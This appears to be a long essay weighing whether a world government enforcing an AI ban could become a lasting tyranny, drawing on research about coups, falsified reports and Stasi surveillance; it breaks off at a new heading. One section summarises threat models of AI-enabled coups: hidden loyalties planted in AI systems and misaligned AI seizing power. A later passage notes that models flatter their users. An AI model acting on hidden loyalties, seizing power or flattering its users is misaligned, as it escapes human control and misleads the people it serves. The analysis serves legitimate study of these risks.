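| Regime | Half have ended after | Share lasting more than 10 years | Share keeping the same form each year | Ten-year survival implied by the yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
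| Military | 5 years | Under 10% | 90% | 33% |
| Hegemonic-party | 20 years | About 75% | 93% | 50% |
| Single-party | 30 years | 95% | 95% | 60% |

The two ways of measuring survival rank the regimes in the same order but give different gaps between them. Part of the difference may come from a strict definition, which counts a single-party regime as having changed its form as soon as one deputy from another party enters parliament, even if the same people stay in charge. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any particular figure.

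Parties may also do less to keep regimes in power than it appears from the table. Magaloni thinks military rule tends to emerge where the opposition is strong and deeply hostile to the government, and such countries would be hard to rule with or without a party.

A ruler gives up some of his own safety for this stability, because a party strong enough to guarantee careers may also be strong enough to dismiss him, as the Soviet party dismissed Khrushchev. Mexico's ruling party could promise each rival a chance at the presidency only because its founder, Plutarco Elías Calles, ruled out re-election for himself. Such a party helps the regime survive, whereas purges mainly protect the leader.

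### Loyal or able subordinates

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that able subordinates are dangerous because they are better at judging when treason will pay. In the loyalty example, suppose one plot in five is certain to succeed and the other four are certain to fail. A mediocre official can't tell them apart, so joining a plot is worth 12 to him, as before. An able official joins only the plot that will succeed. The chance to plot is worth 20 to him on average, and when the right plot comes along, nothing under 100 will keep him loyal. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, tend to choose loyal but mediocre subordinates.

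Alexei Zakharov reaches a similar conclusion in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-off in Dictatorships* (2016) by considering what happens to officials after the ruler falls. A new ruler would probably want to keep a competent finance minister, but an incompetent one depends on the current ruler for his job. If a successful coup would bring the incompetent minister only 30 instead of 100, joining is worth −2 to him, so the ruler doesn't have to pay him to stay loyal.

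Both arguments rest on formal models that explain why a ruler might prefer mediocre officials but don't measure how much worse he governs as a result. Such officials could bring down an ordinary dictatorship by losing a war or bankrupting the state. A world government would face no competitors, but an AI-prevention authority needs capable officials to find hidden data centres and understand new algorithms.

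### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Insiders who remove a ruler may keep the regime in place, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. In another kind of defection, the security forces refuse to defend the regime against a crowd. Paying a few senior allies doesn't prevent this, because the decision may rest with a local commander, or with a conscript who has friends among the protesters.

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The crowd was far larger than the government had expected, because many East Germans had hidden their opinions until then. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many people feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. But three local party officials signed a public appeal for calm, no clear order to shoot came from Berlin, and the local commanders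 held their forces back rather than open fire on their own authority. Just over a week later, Erich Honecker's colleagues removed him as party leader, but it was too late to save the regime, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials tried to save the regime from its own leader. They detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, resisted from the parliament building with a crowd around it. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit and several military commanders refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Gorbachev returned to office, but the Soviet Union broke up four months later.

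A commander's refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown. Before the massacre in Beijing in June 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into the city. The party replaced him, brought in units from other regions and crushed the protests. A government needs only some of its forces to obey. If ten units each have an even chance of refusing and decide independently, the chance that all ten will refuse is about one in a thousand. Regimes are in danger when commanders influence each other's decisions, with each seeing the others hesitate and not wanting to be the only one responsible for killing. Leipzig and Moscow were closer to this.

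### AI soldiers and officials

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could end this dependence on human cooperation. At present, anyone who seizes power needs some soldiers to act, others to stand aside, and officials to run the country afterwards. If AI could do all of these jobs, a very small group could take power and keep it. A head of government might order AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later bought. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy and hacking.

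In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler with such machines could personally control so much power that no coalition that excluded him could govern. Suppressing protests like those in Leipzig in 1989 would no longer depend on people who could choose to hold back.

One reply is that the ruler would have to trust the AI. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims of its own, to seize power, because the plotter has to let the AI take over and can't easily use people to control it while it does. The commenter also suggests that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment was working, since the AI would have handed the power back. Both points can be true, because a reckless attempt might still succeed. But the danger to the ruler doesn't make everyone else much safer. *AGI and Lock-in*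 says that if alignment fails while companies keep building more capable AI, the likely alternative is rule by misaligned AI, not a return to ordinary human politics.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and that armies insist on systems that obey the law, perhaps from several suppliers so that no single company could corrupt them all. AI trained this way might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript. These safeguards could help prevent a coup in a democracy but would do much less against an established tyranny, which writes its own laws and chooses its own suppliers.

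A ruler who wanted to replace people with machines would also need people's help to do it. Generals who saw robots replacing their troops would have good reason to revolt while they still could. But they would face the same coordination problem as any other plotters, and each might hope that someone else would take the risk.

### What current AI would change

Under a ban on advanced AI, a ruler would still have to keep his officers and officials loyal, but current AI could reduce what he must pay for their loyalty. Software that reads senior officers' messages and tracks whom they meet might cut a coup's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1. In the loyalty example, this would lower the payment each ally requires from 12 to 1. Monitoring these people would also take much less work than monitoring a whole population, since only a few thousand people in a country may be in a position to organise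 a coup.

The ruler is most vulnerable to whoever runs the software. The head of the KGB helped to remove Khrushchev in 1964, and another head of the KGB led the plot against Gorbachev in 1991. A ruler can set two agencies to watch each other, but then he has two ambitious security chiefs who might turn on him. He can also keep replacing his chiefs, as Stalin did when he had two heads of his secret police shot, though the next one outlived him.

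Stalin's career suggests that a ruler can become too strong for his allies while still depending on people. In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler's power is his own, but Stalin's consisted mostly of other people's obedience. His power lasted because no group of those people dared to act together. Current AI could help later rulers keep their subordinates divided in this way.

Current AI may do more to prevent soldiers from refusing to shoot. Armed drones that can recognise a person might not be covered by a ban on general AI. An operator hundreds of miles away may find it easier to fire on a crowd than a soldier who can hear it, and a government with drones needs fewer people to agree to shoot. But a small group of operators and technicians might then be able to carry out a coup.

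That exchange could still favour a lasting tyranny. A coup by drone commanders would replace the ruler but might leave the regime in place, whereas refusals by the security forces helped end communist rule in East Germany and the Soviet Union.

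## False information reaching the rulers

The crowd in Leipzig surprised East Germany's leaders, even though their secret police had informers almost everywhere. Officials can mislead a ruler by hiding failures from their superiors, and citizens can do so by hiding their opinions from officials. A harsh ruler gives both groups more to fear, so the measures he uses to protect himself from his enemies may also stop him from identifying them.

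### Officials who report what their superiors want

Gordon Tullock compared reporting in a bureaucracy to "whispering down the lane", the children's game in which a message changes as each child passes it on. According to Econlib's summary of his account, error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. If each layer of officials passes on 90% of the truth it receives, 73% reaches the ruler through three layers and 53% (0.9⁶) through six.

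Honest mistakes do limited harm, because they partly cancel out. If a hundred equally large counties each misjudge the harvest by about 10%, some too high and some too low, the national total will be wrong by only about 1%. Ambition, however, skews every report in the same direction. Tullock also pointed out, according to Mises Wire, that officials gain favour by pleasing their superiors, so they have little reason to report unwelcome truths. If each of six layers of officials adds 10% to the harvest figure, the ruler's figure will be 77% too high, and asking more counties would not reduce the error.

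The worst known case is the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of collectivisation and rapid industrialisation that Mao launched in 1958. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts rural deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) documents that local officials competed to report enormous grain yields because they knew Mao hoped for them. The central government didn't recognise the famine and organise relief until two years after it began.

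Beijing had encouraged these reports. In 1958 it set grain yield targets for most counties based on their location, and all of the targets seem to have been unrealistic. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compare neighbouring counties on either side of the lines where the target changed. These counties should have had similar soil and weather, so any sharp difference in deaths probably came from the target. They find that the targets led the state to take too much grain, and that famine followed.

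Deaths were highest where farmers grew the most food per person, the reverse of the usual pattern. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the state taking a larger share of grain from productive regions and being unable to adjust its demands when the harvest failed. In an invented example, two regions have equal populations, and each person needs 100 units of grain. The fertile region expects to grow 300 units per person and the poor region 150. The state plans to leave 120 in each, so it takes 180 from the fertile region and 30 from the poor one. If both harvests fall 30% short, people in the fertile region keep 30 units each and people in the poor region keep 75. Both regions starve, although together they grew over 50% more than they needed. If officials in the fertile region had exaggerated the expected crop as 330, the state would have taken 210, which is everything their farmers grew.

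Like the shortfall in the example, the real one was avoidable. An earlier version of the same study, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, estimated that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its population needed to survive.

It is much less clear how many people died because officials lied. The economist Kasahara estimates that grain exports explain 12% of the excess deaths, and that the rise in the share of grain the state took between 1957 and 1959 explains about 60%. But a rigid quota can also starve a region whose officials report honestly. Mao also heard some of the truth. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticising the Great Leap. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against "rightists", after which any local official who admitted to hunger risked looking like one of Peng's supporters.

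### Official growth figures and the invasion of Ukraine

Officials in more recent autocracies also exaggerate. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares countries' official growth with the brightness of their lights at night, which satellites record and officials can't easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies report more growth than democracies, even after Martinez allows for many other differences between the countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A country whose economy really grew by 3% a year would report about 4%, and after twenty years its official economy would be about 22% larger than the real one.

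The gap is wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face fewer constraints, which suggests lying rather than a difference in how autocracies use electric light. However, a ruler may publish false figures to impress foreigners and his own people while keeping accurate ones for himself. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly told an American ambassador that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he didn't trust the official figures for his province. Martinez therefore measures how much autocracies mislead the public, and they may mislead their rulers less.

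Collecting accurate figures can also be dangerous. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of Martinez's work, reports that the Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results. Those results were accurate, so the executions gave later statisticians a strong reason not to tell Stalin the truth.

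In February 2022 Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine, apparently expecting to take Kyiv within days. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace) suggests that he had misjudged both Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army. A month into the war, American officials said that his advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly it was going. Neither claim establishes what he heard before the invasion. American officials, who had no reason to fear Putin, had also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, so part of his mistake may have had nothing to do with dictatorship.

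*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a theory of how such mistakes build up, but no direct evidence about this one. In its model, repression makes a ruler safer in the short term but gives him more to lose if he falls from power. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, and his decisions get worse.

### Citizens who hide their opinions

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for when people express a preference that differs from the one they privately hold. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he connects it to revolutions that surprised almost everyone, including the Russian Revolution of 1917, the Iranian Revolution of 1979 and the Arab Spring. Weeks before the February Revolution, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

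*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains how a very small change can start such a revolution. People who dislike the government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can lead many of them to protest. Suppose ten people all hate the regime. Anna protests whatever happens. Boris and Clara will each join only if two people are already protesting. The other seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. Anna therefore protests alone. Now suppose Boris becomes slightly braver and needs only one companion. He joins Anna, so Clara joins too, and each new protester brings in the next until all ten are protesting.

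Even an honest opinion poll would not have warned the ruler, because all ten people hated him both before and after Boris changed. He would have needed to know how many others each person wanted alongside them before taking the risk, and they may not know this themselves. But hidden opinions also protect him, because each of the ten believes that he or she is nearly alone. If he exposed the discontent to measure it, he might start the revolt himself.

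### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter first published in 1998, Wintrobe (2012) observes that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his people really support him. The more they fear him, the less they will say against him, so he has more reason to feel insecure as his power grows.

Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, discovered that he had misjudged his public support in December 1989, when he spoke from a balcony to a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled in Bucharest. In 1968 a crowd in the same square had cheered him for condemning the invasion of Czechoslovakia. This time people jeered, and film of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

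Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, use Ceaușescu's fall to ask whether repression makes a ruler less secure. They point out that repression also lets a ruler put down a revolt more cheaply, because he already pays a large security force. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. The public always cheers a popular ruler, and it may cheer an unpopular one out of fear. The ruler then decides whether to send out his forces. Sending them costs him something but always prevents a revolt. If he doesn't send them, the opposition can revolt, and it will succeed if he is unpopular.

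The table illustrates this model with invented numbers. The ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and the opposition rises up only if it thinks its chance of success is above 30%.

| Repression | Chance that the public cheers an unpopular ruler | Chance that a ruler who hears cheers is popular | Cost of sending out the forces, as a share of what power is worth to him | What happens after the cheers |
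|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 87% | 90% | Nobody rises, so he doesn't need the forces |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 60% | He keeps the forces in barracks and falls 43% of the time |
| Heavy | 90% | 43% | 20% | He sends out the forces and survives |

The moderately repressive ruler gambles because a 57% chance of keeping power is worth more to him than keeping it for certain but losing 60% of its value. The heavily repressive ruler knows even less about his support, but he can treat every crowd as hostile without giving up too much. Ignorance is therefore most dangerous at moderate levels of repression, and a totalitarian regime would probably be more repressive than that.

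This reassurance for tyrants depends on forces that always obey. Ceaușescu's army changed sides the day after his speech.

Gehlbach and colleagues find that a moderately repressive ruler can also protect himself with partly rigged elections. These help him mainly by changing what the opposition believes about his popularity. The opposition stays at home after he wins, as long as he wins honestly often enough for his victories to be believable. With the numbers in the table, he could steal 57% of the elections he would otherwise lose, which would cut his risk of falling after the cheers from 43% to about 18%.

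### Remedies that need no AI

A ruler who suspects his subordinates of lying can ask more than one agency. If two agencies each conceal a failure half the time, and decide independently, both will conceal it only a quarter of the time. But their decisions are unlikely to be independent when they fear the same ruler. Rulers also sometimes ignore what they are told. In 1941 several Soviet intelligence services warned Stalin that Germany was about to attack, and he dismissed them.

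Measurements that officials can't easily alter look more promising. Rulers can use satellites to check claims about crops or factories without asking anybody in the province. They would still have satellites under a ban on advanced AI, but couldn't use them to find out people's opinions.

A ruler can learn what people think by inviting them to complain. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who has worked in the archives of communist Bulgaria, argues that complaints are valuable because people send them voluntarily, and only while they expect an answer. A drop in complaints may therefore mean that citizens have given up on the regime. Complaints also bypass the officials who would otherwise filter the news, so those officials try to stop them. In 2022, during a run on rural banks in Henan province, depositors tried to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly switched the health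 codes on the depositors' phones to red, a status meant for controlling Covid (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*).

A partly free press can also expose bad officials. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that a dictator benefits from this but takes a risk, because citizens read the same articles. A dictator with plenty of oil depends less on competent officials, so he has less to gain from a free press. Peter Lorentzen's 2014 model of Chinese censorship implies that the government should let journalists investigate local corruption in calm times and restrict them when discontent rises. The ruler would then lose this source of information when he most needed it. In a 2026 survey of research on dictatorships, Sonin writes that restricting the media makes administration less efficient.

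Secret polls let a ruler learn what people think without the public learning it too. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) mentions that authoritarian governments quietly run polls that only officials may read. Frightened people may lie to a pollster as well, but tossing a coin can protect them. Each person tosses one in private, says yes if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether he opposes the government. No single yes incriminates anyone, because the coin may have caused it. If 60% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% came from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the population opposes the government.

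This works only if people believe nobody saw the coin, and only if the ruler wants to know the answer. Honecker closed the East German party's secret polling institute in 1979, ten years before the march in Leipzig.

The economic historian Mark Harrison argues in *Secret Leviathan* (2023) that secrecy made the Soviet regime more secure but the Soviet state less capable. Officials spent time registering and guarding secret papers, and people who needed information for their work couldn't get it. Gorbachev later complained that even most members of the Politburo didn't know what the country spent on its military.

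### Whether AI would tell rulers the truth

AI could give rulers more accurate information by reading every village's original records, bypassing the layers of officials who make the figures look better as they pass them up. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, suggests that machines could make governments less dependent on people whose interests differ from their own. The Insider, an investigative outlet covering Russia, predicts that language models will help Beijing detect new signs of discontent and suppress protests before they start. Jennifer Pan, whom Truex interviewed alongside Roberts, thinks nobody knows the net effect, because the same models produce far more text for a government to sort through.

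Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect AI to make rulers' delusions worse. Machine learning finds patterns in whatever data people supply, so if officials falsify the data, the software will reproduce their falsehoods in a form that looks more objective. The designers may also build the ruler's assumptions into it. Suppose the police have mostly arrested members of one minority. Software trained on the arrest records will direct the police back to that minority, they will arrest more of its members, and the new records will seem to confirm the software's predictions. Democracies have this problem too, but people there can protest about it.

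Better technology doesn't help if officials refuse to use it. When Covid appeared in Wuhan, China already had an online system for reporting disease, built after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Local authorities didn't use the system, and they punished a doctor who raised the alarm.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, finds in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that censorship software becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a Chinese company's model for judging political sensitivity. Frightened people avoid sensitive remarks, so the software has few examples to learn from and misses such remarks when a crisis makes people bolder. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helps.

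Farrell reports that adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who could write freely, improved the software significantly. The activist and former Hong Kong legislator Law (2026) is more sceptical in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, saying that people in China use coded language that may not resemble anything on Western platforms, and that outside data doesn't make up for the bias in domestic data. Both could be right if foreign posts improve the software but don't remove all of its bias.

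A world government would have no foreign posts to use. A commenter under Farrell's article retells an old joke in which communism conquers the world and the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost. Caplan thinks a world tyranny would be more secure without free countries, but it would also lose the source of honest speech that Yang found useful.

Yang's experiment concerns software that decides which posts to delete, so it is only indirect evidence about what rulers know. Newer language models learn from much more varied text and may recognise a coded complaint that Yang's software would have missed. Censorship can damage these models too. When Pan was using DeepSeek's chatbot to help relatives plan a visit to the Great Wall, it erased the whole conversation because the subject had turned to Mao. But a government could keep an uncensored version for its own officials,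 just as it keeps the results of secret polls for them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even much better AI wouldn't solve the problem. If ten people in a million are real threats, software that is 99% accurate will catch nearly all of them but will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The arithmetic is correct, but better software could have a lower error rate. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million, there would be about one false alarm. The argument also applies only to finding individuals. A ruler who only wants to know how many people are unhappy can correct for the software's errors if he knows how common they are. If 30% are unhappy and the software misjudges one person in ten either way, it will classify 34% as unhappy, and a statistician can work back to 30%.

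The other objection, that officials can alter what goes into the software, is harder to answer. Local officials will suppress alerts if leaders ask for stability and produce more if leaders ask for vigilance. AI officials with no careers to protect might not do this, but the engineers who built them could still lose their careers or their lives. If Mao had asked an AI about the harvest and punished its makers as he punished Peng, they would have made the next version more agreeable. Current language models already tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers.

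Advanced AI could therefore remove much of the distortion in reports between the village and the capital, but the ruler might still not want bad news. The second premise, that advanced AI could remove the weaknesses of autocracy, is thus less secure for the information problem than for succession or defection. A tyranny that gave up advanced AI might lose less from bad information than from its other weaknesses.

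### When false information ends a regime

The Chinese Communist Party survived one of the deadliest famines in history. In early 1962 Liu Shaoqi, then China's president, told a conference of about 7,000 officials that much of the disaster was man-made. Mao withdrew from day-to-day government for a while, and later destroyed Liu in the Cultural Revolution. Most of the people who starved were peasants, who had no means of removing anyone from power. The army was a more serious worry. Secret military bulletins from 1961, which Tibetan rebels captured, show that commanders were concerned about soldiers whose families were going hungry, but the soldiers stayed loyal.

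*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* mentions disasters such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on the United States, as well as an error that wasn't fatal to the regime, Mao's Great Leap Forward. Foreign armies brought down the German and Japanese regimes, but a world government, with no foreign armies to defeat it, could make mistakes as terrible as Mao's and remain in power. False information could even delay the regime's softening, because a leader who believes his officials' false figures sees less need for reform.

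A regime without foreign enemies is in danger when people who can remove the ruler threaten him and false reports keep him from finding out in time to respond. Honecker and Ceaușescu both misjudged their crowds, but they fell because soldiers held back or changed sides. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* recounts how protests against China's Covid lockdowns in 2022 developed over months despite heavy censorship and surveillance, and ended in open criticism of the national leadership. The government stayed in power, dropping most of the restrictions in December and detaining some of the protesters. It had time to change course because its police had kept obeying.

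Another commenter under Farrell's article doubts that the Chinese Communist Party needs especially reliable data about its subjects, because it has ruled without such data since 1949. He attributes its survival to a cohesive elite and close ties between party and army. Good information can't replace these. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that a ruler who sees a threat still relies on people who may refuse to act against it.

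Judging by the cases, false information can turn a danger the ruler could have handled into one he can't, if somebody is able and willing to remove him. Where nobody is, it mostly affects how many of his subjects die before he changes his policy. This claim is narrower than the first premise, which lists the information problem beside succession and elite defection as if it could end a tyranny by itself.

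## Surveillance and policing done by people

A ruler who can't rely on his officials' reports can hire more people to watch his subjects. East Germany did this more thoroughly than almost any other state. Its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, began destroying its files in late 1989, but protesters occupied its offices before it could finish. As a result, historians know a good deal about how many people it used and what they did. A worldwide force with the same ratio of watchers to subjects would be enormous. Enforcing a ban on advanced AI might take a much smaller force, depending on how many people can build what the ban forbids.

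### The Stasi at world scale

In its last years the Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff and about 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files. East Germany had about 16.4 million people, so there was one employee for every 180 people. The world's population of 8.2 billion is 500 times as large, so watching everyone at that ratio would take about 45 million staff, well above the number of people in all the world's armed forces. Of the informers, 173,000 worked for domestic branches, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. The same ratio worldwide would require just under 90 million informers. These counts are partly estimates. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that historians put the total number of informers at 174,000 until a new study raised it.

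A world government could probably afford such a force. If each employee cost twice the average output per person, 45 million of them would cost about 1.1% of world output, close to what Bostrom expects his neck-worn tags to cost. The Stasi's informers cost less than employees because they kept their ordinary jobs. Most cooperated out of conviction, fewer for money, and fewer still because of blackmail.

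A world regime may find it harder to recruit informers who believe in its cause than to fund them. Over half of East Germany's informers belonged to the ruling party, which had 2.3 million members. A world party of the same relative size would have 1.15 billion members, more than ten times as many as the Chinese Communist Party has now.

The total also exaggerates how many people did the watching, because it includes border controllers, bodyguards, foreign spies and a regiment of guards. Only 12,000 to 13,000 Stasi officers ran informers, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Another entry in the Stasi-Mediathek puts the full-time staff of the branch for churches, culture and underground opposition at almost 1,500. Multiplying staff numbers by 500 gives 45 million people for the entire ministry but only about 750,000 for that branch.

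The Stasi also grew out of step with the danger to the regime. The historian Jens Gieseke, in a volume of the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, shows that its staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, while relations with the West were improving. Its counter-espionage department in Berlin almost quadrupled as Western diplomats, journalists and tourists arrived. A world government would have no such visitors. But Gieseke concludes that only a shortage of money and recruits limited the Stasi's growth, and not by much. Its final size therefore reflects the money and recruits available to East Germany more than the number of staff the regime needed.

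Other dictatorships have managed with far fewer secret police. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens calculates the number of people per member of the internal security services in several regimes. The last column of the table applies each ratio to 8.2 billion people.

| Regime | People per security employee | World force at the same density |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 5,830 | 1.4 million |
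| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 5,090 | 1.6 million |
| Nazi Germany (Gestapo, about 1940) | 2,000 | 4.1 million |
| Philippines under Marcos, 1980s | 1,120 | 7.3 million |
| East Germany | 166 | 49 million |
| North Korea | 124 | 66 million |

The figures probably aren't strictly comparable, since countries divide police work differently between their services. Still, Soviet communism lasted 74 years with about a thirty-fifth of the police density of East Germany, which lasted 41. A lasting tyranny might need many more police than the Soviet Union had, but these cases show little sign that more police make a regime last longer.

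### What the informers did to East German society

The Stasi preferred quiet methods to arrests. It spread rumours about its targets, and people it suspected could lose a promotion or a university place. Their relatives often got into trouble too.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured how Stasi surveillance affected people's later lives. East Germany's central government decided nearly everything, but the Stasi's district offices could choose how to watch their own areas. The study therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, which had the same laws but could have very different numbers of informers. The main type of informer made up between 0.12% and 1.03% of a county's population.

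Lichter and colleagues then grouped people by where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved. In surveys from 2003 and 2008, an increase in informers of a little over a third of the average lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also lowered people's income by €84 a month, raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points and made them less interested in politics. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch also reported lower trust, lower income and more unemployment in the peer-reviewed version, published in 2021.

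People who distrust their neighbours find it harder to organise a revolt, so the damage might have helped the regime. The study can't show that it did, because it compares more and less closely watched places after the regime had fallen. It does support Barnett's expectation that the harm from a police state would outlast it. The lost income would matter less to a world government than it did to East Germany, which bordered the richer West Germany.

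### Who joins the secret police

Argentina's military government, which ruled from 1976 to 1983, relied on an army unit called Intelligence Battalion 601 to track down, kidnap and kill suspected subversives. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel examined the careers of all 4,287 army officers in the battalion's recruitment pool, 152 of whom joined. A typical infantry officer who had come top of his academy class had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion, compared with 9% for one who had come bottom.

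Argentina's army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, so those with poor grades had a reason to accept unpleasant work that their more successful colleagues avoided. The Argentine records help to explain why mediocre officers volunteer for such work, and the models by Egorov and Sonin and by Zakharov explain why a ruler might want them as subordinates.

A tyranny can still find willing police after its founders' beliefs fade, because career anxiety can also motivate officers. A regime can create that anxiety in every generation by having fewer senior posts than ambitious junior officers. But the same anxiety can threaten the ruler. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that a book by Scharpf and Gläßel, which draws on the careers of 15,000 Argentine officers, traces both brutal repression and coups to officers' fear that their careers are stalling. The regime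 might also run short of informers, if most of them have to believe in the cause.

Mediocre officers would be less useful for enforcing a ban on AI, because someone who can intimidate a dissident may not be able to tell whether a data centre is secretly training a new model. A ban might provide the experts, though, since it would end the careers of many AI researchers. Some of them would presumably take jobs tracking down the others, and they would also know better than anyone how to hide a project.

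### Preventing coups or watching the public

Greitens argues that a ruler can't design a secret police that is equally good at preventing coups and controlling popular unrest. A ruler guards against coups by dividing the work between rival agencies and recruiting from the social groups he trusts most, but to watch the public he needs a single organisation that includes people from across society. Saddam Hussein had several intelligence agencies and armed forces that only he coordinated. In East Germany, the Stasi did most of the secret police work.

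Rival agencies gather intelligence badly. Suppose a conspiracy leaves three clues, and each clue reaches one of four agencies at random. If the agencies don't share their files, the chance that one of them has all three is only one in sixteen. Agents recruited from a favoured minority will also hear less of what everyone else is saying.

Greitens also expects such agencies to be more violent, because they can't identify the people who matter and their agents have more to gain from violence. *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2023) reports that recent studies link surveillance by secret police to fewer physical abuses, but that clear evidence on the relationship is lacking.

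The rival guards that De Bruin found useful for defeating coups are a poor basis for surveillance. A ruler who relies on people therefore has to choose between protection from coups and effective surveillance, though he needs both. East Germany chose surveillance, which gave the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, control of an organisation that no other agency could check.

### Watching the watchers

A secret police needs few supervisors relative to its size. If every ten employees need one supervisor, a force of 45 million needs 4.5 million supervisors, who need 450,000 of their own, and so on, for a total of about 5 million extra people, or 11%. The difficulty is that the ruler has to judge for himself whether the top few supervisors are loyal, using reports that have come up through the layers below them.

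Secret police are also unusually hard to supervise. Scharpf and Gläßel point out that these officers need secrecy and independence to do their work and are experts in avoiding surveillance. A second agency often struggles to control them.

The East German party had an office for supervising the Stasi, but the staff of the relevant section were themselves Stasi officers. In 1986 the number of senior Stasi posts on the office's oversight list fell from 94 to 37. When the head of the state planning commission asked for the ministry's total staff numbers and wage bill in 1989, Mielke intervened, and two senior party officials dismissed the request. Honecker later claimed he had repeatedly asked Mielke how many people worked for him and that Mielke had answered 35,000. Gieseke finds this implausible because the ministry could hardly have grown so large without the leadership's knowledge. But no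 known document shows how the leadership dealt with the question.

The Stasi served the party for almost four decades without attempting a coup. A poorly supervised secret police can betray the regime, but it may stay loyal if its officers expect to lose everything when the regime falls. In October 1989, however, the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, backed the colleagues who removed Erich Honecker as party leader.

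### What an AI ban needs watched

An authority that only enforces an AI ban can look for computers rather than monitor people's opinions, and the computers are hard to hide as long as training AI takes many of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the equipment that prints their finest patterns. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city.

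The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries with a staff of about 2,500. An AI inspectorate might need to be larger. If it kept 25 inspectors at each of 2,000 factories and data centres, and one investigator for every ten of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences, it would employ 57,000 people. That is about one eight-hundredth the size of a Stasi scaled up to the world's population. A force this small could not rule the world by itself, although a faction that captured it might use its powers to build a larger one.

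Informers could also help find hidden projects, and they would be much more effective among specialists than among the public. East Germany had one informer for every 89 people, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. At that ratio, a random group of five people has about a 5% chance of including an informer, and a group of about 60 has a 50% chance. If one AI specialist in ten were an informer, the chance would be 41% for a group of five specialists and 88% for a group of twenty.

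That would take 7,000 informers to cover the specialists, 100,000 to cover the main chip companies as well, and millions to cover everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, based on Scher and colleagues' estimates of the size of these groups. Informers on this scale would affect technical workers roughly as the Stasi's informers affected East Germans, even if everyone else lived freely.

### Falling training costs

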